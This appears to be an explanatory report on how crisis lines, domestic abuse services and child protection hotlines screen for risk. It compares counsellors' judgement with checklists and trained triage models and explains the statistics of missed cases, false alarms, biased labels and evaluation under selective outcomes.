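# Human and algorithmic screening for risk in crisis lines, refuges and related services

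## The services, their screening decisions and the arithmetic of error

Crisis lines, domestic abuse services, child protection hotlines and refuges can give a full response to only some of the people who contact them. (A refuge is safe accommodation for people fleeing domestic abuse; Americans call it a domestic violence shelter.) Their workers begin with screening, a quick assessment to decide whether a person gets a fuller assessment or a stronger response. When they cannot help everyone straight away, they also triage people, ordering them by urgency. Some workers rely on their own judgement, some on a checklist or a computed score, and many on a mixture.

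Every screening method makes two kinds of mistake. A missed case is a person in serious danger who is graded below the threshold for a strong response, and a false alarm is a person graded above it who is not in serious danger. A service considering a score needs to know how often the score and its own workers make each mistake. It also needs to know whether they make it on the same people, since a score that misses exactly the cases the workers miss won't catch anyone they overlook.

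Researchers have studied risk screening in police forces, child protection agencies and hospital emergency departments much more than in refuges. A result from one setting applies to another only to the extent that their decisions are similar.

### What each service has to decide

The 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline is the American national crisis line, a network of more than 200 local centres that people reach by call, text or chat. The Pew Charitable Trusts reported in *4 Years Later, 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Shows Successes and Opportunities* (2026) that the line has had more than 23 million contacts since its launch in July 2022, and that it had 11.5% more in the first quarter of 2026 than in the same quarter of 2025.

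A crisis line has to decide whom to answer first. This is hardest on text services, where messages pile up in a queue. When the American charity Crisis Text Line started in 2013, its counsellors read every waiting message and picked the most urgent by gut feeling, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Using Data to Help People in Distress Get Help Faster*. The charity later used an algorithm to order the queue. Crisis Text Line's *Detecting Crisis* describes an evening of record demand in December 2017 when the algorithm moved a first message about an overdose to the top of the queue and a counsellor replied within 20 seconds. The charity chose this example itself, and it shows how the algorithm works but not how often it succeeds. Trans Lifeline, by contrast, keeps machine learning out of its support altogether, according to Neville's *When Help Isn't Fully Human* (2025).

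The line must also decide whether to send emergency help. Under the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline's *Suicide Safety Policy* (2024), counsellors must ask about suicide in every conversation and do a safety assessment for anyone who reports having had suicidal thoughts in the past few days. If counsellors then judge the risk to be imminent, they must start with the least invasive step that will secure the person's safety. Sending emergency services without consent is a last resort, for people who cannot or will not act to keep themselves safe, or who have already begun an attempt.

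Such dispatches are rare. *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal* (Drapeau, 2024), a white paper from the organisation that runs 988, reports 38,759 in 1,968,317 calls, or 2.0%, at the centres that provided data between late 2019 and 2023. Where the records show whether the caller had agreed, about half had. Police attend even fewer contacts, with a median of 1% in NRI's *Behavioral Health Crisis System Outcomes and Information Technology, 2025* (2025), which draws on profiles of the American states. Fear of a dispatch is much more common than a dispatch itself. In a 2023 poll of 5,052 adults that Drapeau cites, 41% worried that contacting 988 would bring the police, and 40% that they would have to go to hospital against their will. A false alarm can therefore harm people other than the caller if it discourages them from calling.

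In domestic abuse cases, police officers and advocates (specialists who support victims) grade the risk, and the grade affects which protection the victim gets. British agencies take the most serious cases to a multi-agency risk assessment conference, where they plan protection together.

Calls to a child protection hotline usually come from a third party, such as a teacher or a neighbour. A call screener, who never speaks to the child, decides whether to open an investigation. Since August 2016, screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have also seen a computed estimate of the child's risk of harm within two years, according to the county human services department's page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*.

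A refuge allocates a fixed number of beds, so its screening errors have different consequences from a hotline's. A false alarm at a hotline uses up staff time and may send an investigator to a family that did not need one. In a full refuge, giving a bed to a person in less danger means turning away someone in more danger.

### Four ways of screening

Skeem and Monahan (2011), in *Current Directions in Violence Risk Assessment*, placed risk assessment methods on a continuum, replacing psychologists' older division into clinical (a professional's judgement) and actuarial (a statistical formula). They split an assessment into four steps: choosing the risk factors, measuring them, combining the measurements and producing a final estimate. The more of these steps follow a rule, the closer a method is to the rule-based end of the continuum.

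Unstructured judgement leaves the most to the worker, who decides what to look for, how much weight to give each sign and where to set the threshold. The early counsellors at Crisis Text Line came close to this, choosing from the queue by gut feeling.

In structured professional judgement, workers cover a fixed set of questions but grade the risk themselves. The 988 safety assessment is an example, because every centre must cover the same core elements but counsellors judge whether the risk is imminent without using a total score. DASH, the checklist that British police and advocates use for domestic abuse, mostly takes this approach too. It has a numeric threshold, but *Risk pathways and our position on DASH* (2025), by SafeLives, a charity that helped to develop the checklist, is explicit that workers may refer a case on their judgement alone.

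A points checklist also combines the answers by a rule, in which each answer earns points and the total sets the grade. A very crude rule can still work. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) describe a 1928 study in which the sociologist Burgess predicted the parole outcomes of 3,000 Illinois offenders. He took 21 facts about each offender, such as age and number of previous offences, and counted how many were favourable and how many unfavourable, giving every fact the same weight.

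A trained model gets its weights from past cases. The Allegheny tool computes its score from the county's linked records, and Crisis Text Line's model works from the words in a texter's first messages. In this report, an automated score is a grade that a fixed formula or a trained model computes from answers, records or text. The points checklist and trained models both produce automated scores, as does Spain's VioGén system, which grades domestic abuse cases from police officers' answers.

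Skeem and Monahan found little evidence that accuracy rises steadily along this scale, at least among instruments that researchers had already validated. None of those instruments predicted violence clearly better than another.

The scale also shows why the phrase "human against algorithm" can mislead. An officer who fills in a points checklist has to decide whether a partner's behaviour counts as controlling or whether a threat was serious, and the form only adds up the points. Human judgement enters trained models through the label, the recorded answer from which a model learns. Crisis Text Line's *Embracing AI to Save Lives* says the charity trained its model on the opening messages of texters whom counsellors later rated as high-risk in a survey after the conversation. The model therefore learned to predict the counsellors' opinion. Once a score exists, a worker can often override it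 by departing from the grade or action it recommends. A study that compares people with a score is thus often comparing two mixtures of human judgement and calculation, and its result depends on which steps differed.

In 1941 Wittman built a 30-item scale to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Many of the items were psychiatrists' impressions, some of them very speculative. According to Grove and Meehl, the scale predicted correctly for 90% of the patients who went into remission, compared with 52% for the psychiatric staff judging at a conference. For patients who did not improve, the figures were 85% and 49%. The comparison probably overstated the staff's accuracy, because the outcome ratings were not fully independent of their forecasts. If the result is right, the psychiatrists had made useful observations but combined them badly. A refuge or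 hotline could in principle keep its workers' observations and change only the way it combines them.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a service screens 10,000 people and 100 of them are in serious danger. The base rate, meaning the share of people screened who are in serious danger, is 1%.

Sensitivity is the share of people truly at risk whom the screening flags. If it is 80%, the service catches 80 of the 100 and misses 20. Specificity is the share of people not at risk whom the screening leaves unflagged. If it is 90%, the service rightly leaves 8,910 of the other 9,900 alone and raises 990 false alarms. Workers now have 1,070 flagged people in front of them, of whom 80 are in danger. The share of flagged people who are truly at risk is the positive predictive value, and here it is about 7.5%:

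(0.80 × 0.01) ÷ (0.80 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.99) = 0.008 ÷ 0.107 ≈ 0.075

That is about twelve false alarms for each person caught, even though the method's sensitivity and specificity both sound respectable. This happens because 10% of the very large group who are not in danger is many more people than 80% of the very small group who are. The flag is still informative, since a flagged person is seven and a half times as likely to be in danger as the average contact, and the chance for an unflagged person falls to about 1 in 450. But a service cannot treat the flag as a finding that the person is in danger.

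Overall accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, is nearly useless here. The screening in the example is right 89.9% of the time, while a worker who flagged nobody would be right 99% of the time and miss all 100 people at risk.

The positive predictive value depends on the base rate as well as the method. If 10% of the people screened are in serious danger, the same sensitivity and specificity give 800 caught and 900 false alarms, a positive predictive value of 47%. If only 0.1% are in serious danger, they give 8 caught and 999 false alarms, a positive predictive value of under 1%. A checklist that works well for victims the police have already seen may therefore produce too many false alarms for a general helpline to handle.

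No one knows the true base rate on a crisis line. The 988 centres sent emergency services on 2.0% of calls and recorded 66,209 calls, or about 3.4%, as imminent risk. Both figures reflect counsellors' decisions, so they include false alarms and leave out the people the counsellors missed.

A service can change the balance between missed cases and false alarms without changing its screening method. It does this by moving the threshold, which is the score at which a strong response begins. The table keeps the 10,000 contacts and the 1% base rate. It assumes that scores for people in danger and for everyone else follow bell curves with the same spread, and that people in danger score higher on average.

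| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 53% | 98% | 53 | 47 | 198 | 21% |
| Middle | 80% | 90% | 80 | 20 | 990 | 7.5% |
| Low | 95% | 70% | 95 | 5 | 2,970 | 3% |

Moving from the high threshold to the middle one catches 27 more people but adds 792 false alarms, or about 29 for each extra person caught. Moving to the low threshold catches another 15 and adds 1,980 false alarms, or about 132 for each. Statistics alone can't determine which threshold a service should use, because the choice depends on the consequences of a missed case and of a false alarm in that service, and on how many strong responses it can deliver.

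Workers who use no score also have thresholds, though nobody writes them down. Drapeau reproduces figures from 2007 for four centres in the network that preceded 988. One centre sent emergency services for 0.5% of its calls and another for 8.5%. Differences between callers may explain some of the gap, but the network took it as a sign of substantial differences in how centres defined imminent risk or responded to it.

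Researchers can compare scores without fixing a threshold by using the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen non-case. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC is useful for deciding whom to answer first, which requires only a ranking, but it is a poor guide to deciding whether to send help. All three rows of the table come from one score with an AUC of about 0.93, which most researchers would call excellent, yet at the middle threshold more than nine in ten of its flags are false alarms.

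### Clinical against statistical prediction

Psychologists were comparing professional judgement with formulas long before crisis lines used models. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that had tried both on the same people, and by his count the formula did at least as well as the professionals in every one. Grove and Meehl later reported on 136 studies, which Grove and four colleagues published in full in 2000. The subjects ranged from medical diagnosis to parole violation and success in training. The formula was clearly better in 64 studies, the two were about equal in another 64, and the professionals were clearly better in 8, where "clearly" meant a gap of roughly the size of 60% against 50% correct. Training and experience made little difference. In most of the studies the professionals had all the formula's information and more, which is evidence against the claim that workers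 do better because they know more about the case.

These are averages over whole groups, but a crisis line or refuge worries most about a rare case. The screening in the example misses 20 cases and raises 990 false alarms, a total of 1,010 errors. A method that missed 80 cases and raised 930 false alarms would have the same overall accuracy. Burgess's parole study had a similar imbalance. The prison psychiatrists were slightly better than his count at predicting who would succeed on parole and much worse at predicting who would fail. They also left a sizeable share of cases undecided. Grove and Meehl excluded some comparisons in which professionals could reserve judgement in this way. That is fair in a contest between methods, but a crisis line counsellor who is unsure can keep the caller talking or ask a supervisor.

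Workers and a score can have equal sensitivity and still miss different people. If each catches 80 of the 100 people in danger, they may both miss the same 20, or each may miss a different 20. In the second case, a service that acted on either flag would catch all 100, but it could face up to 1,980 false alarms instead of 990. Readers cannot distinguish the two cases if a study reports only how many people each method caught.

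## What counts as a missed case

To count missed cases, researchers need to know who was in serious danger, and no service has a record of that. Instead, they judge a screening method against a label, which may be another worker's rating, an expert panel's verdict, later harm that appears in official records, or a later death. What counts as missed depends on the label, and a method that does better than another on one label can do worse on a different one.

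*Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a consensus document, recommends that anyone documenting a health dataset explain who chose the labels and how they produced them. They should also warn readers where a label depends on individual discretion or on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the thing of interest. Nearly every label in crisis and abuse work needs that warning, because ratings depend on discretion and a recorded assault is a proxy for danger.

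### Ratings by workers and experts

Counsellors' ratings are the easiest labels to get because services already hold them. In *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls*, Ma, El Hachem and colleagues (2026) used the risk answers that operators at Lebanon's national helpline had recorded. They acknowledge that their model can at best reproduce the operators' judgement, including its mistakes.

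Suppose 1,000 people text a crisis line and 100 of them are in serious danger. The counsellors rate 120 texters as high-risk, of whom 80 are in serious danger and 40 are not. One model copies the counsellors' ratings exactly. A second model flags the same 80 people in danger, 15 of the 20 whom the counsellors missed, and only 10 of the counsellors' 40 false alarms. The second model is better because its sensitivity is 95%, compared with the counsellors' 80%, and it raises a quarter as many false alarms.

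A researcher who tests both models against the counsellors' ratings will reach the opposite conclusion. The copy agrees with all 120 high ratings, so its measured sensitivity is 100%, while the better model agrees with only 90, so its measured sensitivity is 75%. The researcher counts the 15 extra people the better model caught as false alarms, and the 30 false alarms it avoided as missed cases.

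A study of this kind can't show that a machine catches cases that people miss, because its labels are based on the assumption that the counsellors missed nobody. It does measure how well a model predicts the counsellors' judgments, which is useful for ordering a queue.

Training a model on counsellors' ratings is less of a problem than testing it on them. A model that learns from many counsellors may average out their individual mistakes, and so be more accurate than most of them. But it will still learn the mistakes they share, so if counsellors tend to underrate the risk to people who sound calm, the model will too. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* argues that observational data alone cannot expose this sort of bias, because a group's lower ratings may reflect either lower risk or prejudice in the raters. Telling the two apart may take a specially designed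 experiment.

An independent rating of the same conversation is a fairer test, because it allows for both the first counsellor and the model to be wrong. Experts on a panel also have time to reread and discuss. They should not see the original grade, the model's score or what happened to the caller afterwards, since any of these could sway them. They can't detect a danger that the caller concealed. A panel that reads transcripts has the same information as a text model but less than the counsellor, who heard the caller's voice. If the counsellor rightly reacted to something in the voice, the panel may mark that as an error.

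### Harm that researchers cannot see

Later harm is a better label in one respect, because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the call. But researchers learn the outcome for only some of the people screened. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) explain this problem with bail decisions in *The Selective Labels Problem*. A court finds out whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases him. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) had the same problem when they compared an algorithm with bail judges in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*.

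Missed cases are hard to find in a child protection hotline's records. Allegheny County's screening tool combines two models, one predicting whether the county will remove a child from home and the other whether someone will call about the child again (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*). Removal follows an investigation, so if a screener wrongly closes a call, the county doesn't investigate and the removal data contain no sign of the mistake. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) therefore uses a second call within six months as its outcome, which the county can observe for every child. But a second call depends on a teacher or neighbour noticing something and reporting it, and a child can come to harm without one.

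Selective labels also make it tempting to predict workers' decisions instead of outcomes. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) includes simulations in which models can learn outcomes only from the calls that screeners chose to investigate. All the models that used outcomes got worse, while the model that predicted the screeners' decisions was unaffected because every call has a decision.

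Many callers to crisis lines are anonymous, so researchers can't look for them in hospital or death records. Victims of domestic abuse often don't report an assault, and the police then count them as safe.

Death is the outcome most likely to be recorded, provided that researchers can link the record to the caller, but it is rare. If 5 of 10,000 callers later die by suicide, each death changes a method's sensitivity by 20 percentage points, so a large difference between two methods may come from one person. When researchers count only deaths, a caller who was graded low risk and then survived a near-fatal attempt counts as correctly graded. One method can therefore miss fewer cases than another when researchers count deaths, but more when they count attempts.

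### When protection changes the outcome

The second difficulty with using later harm as the measure is that a good screening decision can prevent it. Suppose police officers grade 100 of 1,000 domestic abuse victims as high-risk. Without help, 40 of these 100 would suffer another attack, but protection reduces this to 20. The 900 victims with lower grades get no extra protection, and 90 of them suffer another attack.

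Without protection, 130 people would have been attacked again, and the officers had graded 40 of them as high-risk, a sensitivity of 31%. Protection prevented the attacks on 20 of those 40, so the police records show only 110 victims, of whom 20 had been graded high-risk. A researcher who works from the records will report a sensitivity of 18%, and would have reported zero if protection had worked every time. The positive predictive value also falls, from 40% to 20%, because the 20 people whom protection saved are counted as false alarms.

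This can reverse the result of a comparison with a score. Suppose a researcher later runs a computed score on the same 1,000 victims. It flags 100 people, all from the 900 with lower grades, and 30 of those flagged were attacked.

| | Officers' high grades | Score's flags |
|---|---|---|
| Victims flagged | 100 | 100 |
| Attacks without protection | 40 | 30 |
| Attacks on record | 20 | 30 |
| True sensitivity | 40/130 = 31% | 30/130 = 23% |
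| Observed sensitivity | 20/110 = 18% | 30/110 = 27% |

The officers were better, but the score looks better in the records because nobody acted on its flags to prevent the attacks it predicted. The two lists would usually overlap, which would shrink the effect.

Uneven reporting can have the opposite effect. Police who stay in touch with high-risk victims may learn of a larger share of the attacks on them. If officers learn of three-quarters of the attacks on the high-risk group and half of those on everyone else, they record 15 attacks on the first group and 45 on the second, and the observed sensitivity is 15/60, or 25%. That is closer to the truth than 18%, but only because two errors partly cancel out. A researcher who sees only the 25% can't tell how large either error is.

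Protection also distorts what a model learns from these records. The model will underestimate the risk to people who resemble the 100 high-risk victims. If the police relied on its scores, they could withdraw protection from people whom that protection had been helping.

### Statistical remedies

D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that these problems all arise because the data for an evaluation come from the same decision system that the evaluators want to improve. Statisticians have three main ways of dealing with this, and each depends on an assumption that the data can't fully confirm.

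The most cautious approach is to give bounds, a range that must contain the true figure. Say a hotline investigates 400 of 1,000 calls, finds 60 children in serious danger, and closes the other 600 calls without learning whether those children were in danger. If none of them was, the screeners' sensitivity was 100%, and if all were, it was 9%. That range is too wide to be useful, so researchers might narrow it by assuming that danger was no more common among the closed calls than among the investigated ones, where it was 15%. In that case, at most 90 children were missed, and sensitivity was at least 60/150, or 40%.

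That in effect assumes the screeners did no worse than chance. Grogger, Jordan and Kirchmaier (2026), in *Explaining the Predictive Performance of Police in Cases of Domestic Abuse*, found that police in England and Wales sometimes did worse than chance, even after adjusting for the effect of officers' predictions on the outcome. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives bounds for when the decision-maker has information that isn't in the records, and gives exact estimates only under stronger assumptions about which cases get a label.

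Another remedy uses differences in strictness between decision-makers. Suppose one bail judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and another releases 80. Lakkaraju and colleagues' method, called contraction, starts with the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes the court knows. The algorithm picks the 10 it rates riskiest to detain, and researchers compare the outcomes of the remaining 80 with those of the strict judge's 80. They never have to guess what a detained defendant would have done, so the method still works when judges respond to things that are not in the file. Kleinberg and colleagues also used differences between judges.

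The judges must have comparable defendants, as they would if the court assigned cases at random. Researchers also need a judge who is lenient enough. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* explains its related method with the extreme case of a hypothetical judge who releases nearly everyone, and whose cases therefore show the average risk of all defendants.

In the domestic abuse example, the equivalent would be an officer who graded no one as high-risk. Of 1,000 comparable victims, 130 would be attacked again. Subtracting the 90 attacks on people whom the other officers graded lower leaves 40, and 40 out of 130 gives the true sensitivity of 31%. No police force would allow an officer to grade this way, so researchers have to extrapolate from officers who differ much less. They must also assume that those officers differ only in how they grade. If the ones who give few high grades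 also make more arrests, the estimate will be wrong.

The remaining remedy is to model what would have happened without the intervention. Coston and colleagues applied it to more than 30,000 calls to the Allegheny hotline. They redefined sensitivity as the share of flagged cases among children who would be the subject of another call if the county did not investigate. To estimate it, they fitted one model of the risk without an investigation and another of the chance that screeners would investigate. They then computed for each call:

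estimated outcome = s + (1 − T) ÷ (1 − p) × (Y − s)

Here s is the predicted risk without an investigation, p is the chance of an investigation, T is 1 if the county investigated and 0 if it didn't, and Y is 1 if there was another call and 0 if there wasn't. For an investigated call, the second term is zero, so the formula uses the prediction unchanged. For a call that screeners closed, the formula corrects the prediction by its error, giving the error more weight if screeners usually investigate similar calls. When p is 0.8, the error is multiplied by five, because the closed call represents itself and four similar calls that the county investigated. Statisticians call this a doubly robust estimate because it is valid as long as the model for either s or p is right.

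Which of two risk models appeared better depended on how they were evaluated. One was trained on all calls, including those where an investigation may have prevented further trouble, and the other only on calls that screeners closed. The first model did better on the recorded outcomes, the two tied on closed calls alone, and the second did better on the doubly robust estimate.

At the county's screening rate at the time, about half of all calls, the first model would have screened out nearly 50% of the cases in which social workers later removed a child from home, and the second would have screened out 27%. This comparison assumes that social workers mostly remove the right children. Coston and colleagues also tried their method on 100,000 invented cases, for which they knew the right answer. Their method came closest to it, while the standard evaluation rated the worse model higher.

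This approach works only if the data include everything that influenced both the screener's decision and the outcome. As *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) points out, other methods of this family make the same assumption and give misleading results when it is false. Coston and colleagues can't test the assumption, but they consider it reasonable in Allegheny, where the data include the screeners' own ratings of risk and danger. It would be harder to defend for a crisis line that stores little beyond a final grade.

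Every kind of call must also have had some chance of not being investigated. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this is rarely realistic, because people decide obvious cases the same way every time. If screeners always investigate a report of a broken arm, no one can learn from the data what happens when they don't. Coston and colleagues suggest leaving such cases out, since a screener who already knows what to do doesn't need a score. That reasoning doesn't apply to calls that screeners always close, because the screeners may all be making the same mistake.

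### A suicide attempt five months after the call

Suppose a caller tells a crisis line in January that she has had suicidal thoughts. She has no plan and agrees to see her doctor, and the counsellor rates her as low risk. In late May her partner dies in an accident. In June she attempts suicide and survives.

Suppose a counsellor rates a caller as low risk in January, and between three and six months later she survives a suicide attempt that is treated in hospital. A second counsellor or an expert panel, working only from the January call, would probably agree with the low rating and so would not count her as a missed case. A researcher who counts hospital-treated attempts within six months would count her, but one who stops at three months or counts only deaths would not.

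De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish diagnostic tasks, where people could in principle know the truth at the time, from prognostic tasks, where they must predict the future and some uncertainty is unavoidable. Whether the caller needs an ambulance tonight is mostly a diagnostic question. The counsellor answered it correctly, so it would be unreasonable to call that answer a miss because of an accident in May.

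Whether she should get follow-up calls over the next six months is a prognostic question, and here the low rating is more open to criticism. If she had described two earlier attempts, a service that offers follow-up should perhaps have graded her higher, even if her partner had lived and she had never made another attempt. Whether the grade was right depends on what the counsellor could have found out in January, and the attempt in June is only weak evidence that it was wrong.

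Callers can also be graded correctly as low risk and still make an attempt. If 1,000 such callers each have a 1% chance of an attempt within six months, about 10 of them will make one, and those 10 will appear as missed cases in any study that uses recorded attempts. This matters little when comparing counsellors with a score if both graded the same callers for the same period. It does matter if the counsellors were judging the danger that night and the score was built to predict hospital records over six months. Testing both against the hospital records would then favour the score, because only the score was meant to predict them.

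## How counsellors and automated triage perform on crisis lines

Counsellors can rate only the danger they know about, and they learn about most of it by asking. RAND, an American research organisation, lists three questions that the national lifeline network recommended for every caller: whether they are thinking of suicide now, whether they have thought about it in the past two months, and whether they have ever tried to kill themselves. Counsellors should ask all three, whatever the caller answers. Counsellors on 988 must still ask about suicide.

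### How often counsellors ask

Mishara and colleagues listened silently to 2,611 calls to 14 American centres to compare recommended practice with what helpers did. They concluded in *Comparing models of helper behavior to actual practice in telephone crisis intervention* (2007) that helpers did not assess suicide risk systematically and that centres differed greatly in quality. According to Mishara's figures in the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline's *Background Paper NSPL Risk Assessment Standards* (2016), helpers did not ask about suicidal thoughts on 723 of 1,431 calls, just over half.

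Some of those callers may have given no reason to ask, but helpers also left out questions when they already knew of suicidal thoughts. On 474 calls the helper had learned of such thoughts, either by asking or because the caller mentioned them, and on 46% of these calls the helper asked nothing about the means. On 159 calls the helper knew that the caller was considering suicide and by what method, but on only 30 of them did the helper ask whether an attempt was already under way, although the answer can determine whether the caller needs an ambulance.

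The same helpers often did some good, since a helper can comfort a caller without finding out how much danger the caller is in. By the end of the call, about half the callers were less confused about what to do next, and 40% were more hopeful.

RAND's *Suicide Prevention Hotlines in California* describes a later evaluation that found similar differences between centres. Evaluators visited ten hotlines and rated 241 calls. The share of callers at risk of suicide ranged from 3% at one centre to 57% at another, and how well centres followed the rules on asking about suicide also varied considerably. Chance accounts for some of that range, because there were only about 24 calls per centre. Centres that seldom ask will also tend to find fewer callers at risk.

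Counsellors often do not assess suicide risk, even when their service requires it. *Depression stigma and management of suicidal callers* reports a survey of counsellors at a telephone emergency service that does not require them to ask about suicide. Of those surveyed, 26% never asked concrete questions about suicide risk or did so only if the caller raised the subject. The paper also cites studies of services where risk assessment was mandatory, which found that counsellors did it on only 50% to 60% of calls. In the survey, counsellors who knew more about suicide, or held less stigma about depression, asked more readily. Joiner (2007), who set out the reasoning behind the American network's standards, treats staff reluctance as a threat to the whole service.

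Failing to ask callers about suicide limits how sensitive screening can be. Suppose 100 callers are suicidal and counsellors ask 50 of them, all of whom answer truthfully. If 15 of the other 50 bring it up themselves, the counsellors know about 65 people. Even if they grade all 65 correctly, they miss the other 35, so sensitivity is at most 65%.

### What callers hold back

Telephone workers often depend on callers to say that they are suicidal, but callers don't always answer truthfully. *Patterns of Signs That Telephone Crisis Support Workers Associate with Suicide Risk* also cites neuroscience research suggesting that suicidal people may be less able to identify and describe their emotions. *Relationship between suicidal ideation and family problems among young callers*, a study of a Japanese hotline, notes that people with more serious suicidal thoughts are more likely to see helpers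 as the enemy. Many of them may never call, so no method of screening calls would identify them.

Callers may also worry about what an honest answer will lead to. Gould, Lake and colleagues (2016), in *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline*, analysed 491 reports on callers whom counsellors at eight American centres had judged to be at imminent risk. The counsellors got the caller to help keep themselves safe on 76.4% of these calls, and sent emergency services without the caller's collaboration on 24.6%. Counsellors do the latter far less often for callers in general, so a caller who wants to avoid a visit from the police has a reason to play down a suicide plan.

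Trained volunteers and experts grade finished conversations fairly similarly. In *Predicting imminent suicide risk in a crisis hotline chat using machine learning* (Levi-Belz, Grimland and colleagues, 2025), three clinical psychologists reread 600 chats from Sahar, an Israeli service. Volunteers had labelled 200 of the chats as non-suicidal, 200 as general suicide risk and 200 as imminent risk, but the psychologists did not know these labels. Agreement between the volunteers and psychologists was 0.73 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With three groups of equal size, this means they gave the same label to about 82% of the chats and different labels to roughly 108. Kappa doesn't show how many of those 108 the volunteers had graded too low.

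### How software orders the queue

On a text line, automated triage starts before a counsellor replies. Software uses the first few messages to score how likely the texter is to be at high risk, and the score sets the texter's place in the queue. A counsellor then answers whoever is at the top and assesses their risk in conversation.

Crisis Text Line describes the first version of its triage system as a list of 50 words, such as "die" and "cut", which staff chose largely by instinct. Texters who used any of these words went to the top of the queue. The charity dates the list to its launch, so its counsellors may never have relied on gut feeling alone. The list wrongly flagged people who wrote that they were not suicidal, and it missed a texter who was walking towards a bridge.

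The charity replaced the list with a model based on pointwise mutual information, a measure of how strongly a phrase goes with an outcome:

PMI = log (share of texters using the phrase who are high-risk ÷ share of all texters who are high-risk)

Suppose 2% of all texters are high-risk, but 20% of those who mention "a whole bottle" are. The ratio is 10, and the phrase's score is the logarithm of that ratio. The score is positive, so the phrase counts towards a high grade. A phrase that is equally common among high-risk and other texters has a ratio of 1 and a score of zero. "My friend died by suicide" could score below zero, although "suicide" is one of the most alarming words on the old list.

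Crisis Text Line tested the new model on more than 45,000 conversations and claimed 90.2% accuracy, with 52% fewer false alarms and a 13% lower miss rate than its keyword list. It did not compare the model with counsellors reading the same messages, though it presented the result as a victory over human gut feeling. The accuracy figure means little without the share of texters who were high-risk. The 13% is a relative change, and the charity's post doesn't give the starting rate. If the list missed 40 of every 100 high-risk texters, the model would miss about 35. The test measured agreement with counsellors' survey ratings, so the counsellors' mistakes counted as correct answers.

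That post dates from July 2017. A follow-up by Crisis Text Line describes a newer group of deep neural networks that identified 86% of people at severe imminent risk. The charity said it could now answer 94% of high-risk texters within five minutes. It did not publish a false alarm rate alongside these figures, and its current system may well be different.

Waiting times measure more directly whether a triage queue gets help to high-risk texters sooner. Swaminathan, López and colleagues (2023), in *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention*, cite the charity's finding that the median wait for these texters fell from 8 minutes to 3, and the 75th percentile from 35 minutes to 11.

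Reordering a queue doesn't add any counsellors, however, so some people must wait longer. Suppose 40 people are waiting, ten of them in serious danger, and counsellors answer one person a minute. If they answer in order of arrival, the average wait is 20.5 minutes. Now suppose software moves 12 people to the front, eight of whom are in danger. Those eight wait an average of 6.5 minutes, but the two in danger whom the software missed wait an average of 26.5, six minutes longer than they would have without it. Every flagged texter who joins the queue later pushes them back further.

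### Crisis messages to a telehealth provider

Swaminathan and colleagues built a system, CMD-1, for a large American telehealth provider whose patients could message their clinicians at any time, and sometimes did so in a crisis. The system looked for suicidal or homicidal thoughts, self-harm and domestic violence. It first filtered out messages that contained no phrase from a list of crisis terms. A statistical model then estimated each remaining message's probability of being a crisis, and the system alerted crisis specialists to any message above 1%. Specialists reviewed each alert before anyone contacted the patient, and staff still reviewed the other messages as usual.

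The researchers tested CMD-1 on 102,471 messages from October 2022, of which about 1 in 200 was a crisis. They report a sensitivity of 97.5% and a specificity of 97.0%, but their counts show that these figures describe only the second stage, when a model checks the messages selected by a word filter. The filter passed 9,795 messages to the model, including 529 crises. The model caught about 516 of the crises and raised about 266 false alarms, or roughly nine a day. Specificity across all the messages was therefore higher, at 99.7%.

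The whole system's sensitivity was lower because the filter had already discarded some crises. The paper reports four of these in its analysis of failures, with phrases such as "tired of being alive" that were not on the filter's list, but 28 in its table of messages. The system's sensitivity was about 97% if the filter discarded four crises and 93% if it discarded 28.

Response times fell from an average of more than nine hours to a median of about nine minutes. Comparing an average with a median exaggerates the change somewhat, since a few messages left overnight can raise an average a great deal while hardly affecting a median. A drop this large is hard to explain by the choice of statistic alone, but there was no comparison group.

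CMD-1 would probably be less accurate on a crisis line. In an earlier test on 481 messages, at the same 1% threshold, its specificity was 12%. The researchers had drawn that sample largely from the week before a patient's crisis, so even the non-crisis messages were often bleak. In October the model mostly had to distinguish crises from everyday messages, such as a patient thanking staff for arranging an appointment. Almost everyone who contacts a crisis line is distressed, so their messages probably resemble the earlier sample more closely.

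### Models that use the whole conversation

Some models grade a conversation after it has ended, so they have much more text to analyse but can't be used to order a queue. A supervisor could use them to find conversations that need review.

Broadbent, Medina Grespan and colleagues (2023), in *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk*, trained a neural network on conversations from SafeUT, a crisis text service in Utah and neighbouring states. Counsellors had rated 14.7% of the 5,992 conversations in the dataset as moderate risk or higher. On conversations it had not seen before, the model flagged 62% of these higher-risk conversations and 7% of the others. A simpler model based on word counts had almost the same AUC (0.88 against 0.90) but flagged only 40% of the higher-risk conversations. Since the two models ranked conversations almost equally well, much of the difference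 probably came from their thresholds for flagging.

The researchers then had four people reread every conversation on which the neural network and the counsellor disagreed, which few others have done. Of the 32 conversations that only the counsellor had rated higher-risk, the reviewers agreed with the counsellor on 17 and with the model on 15.

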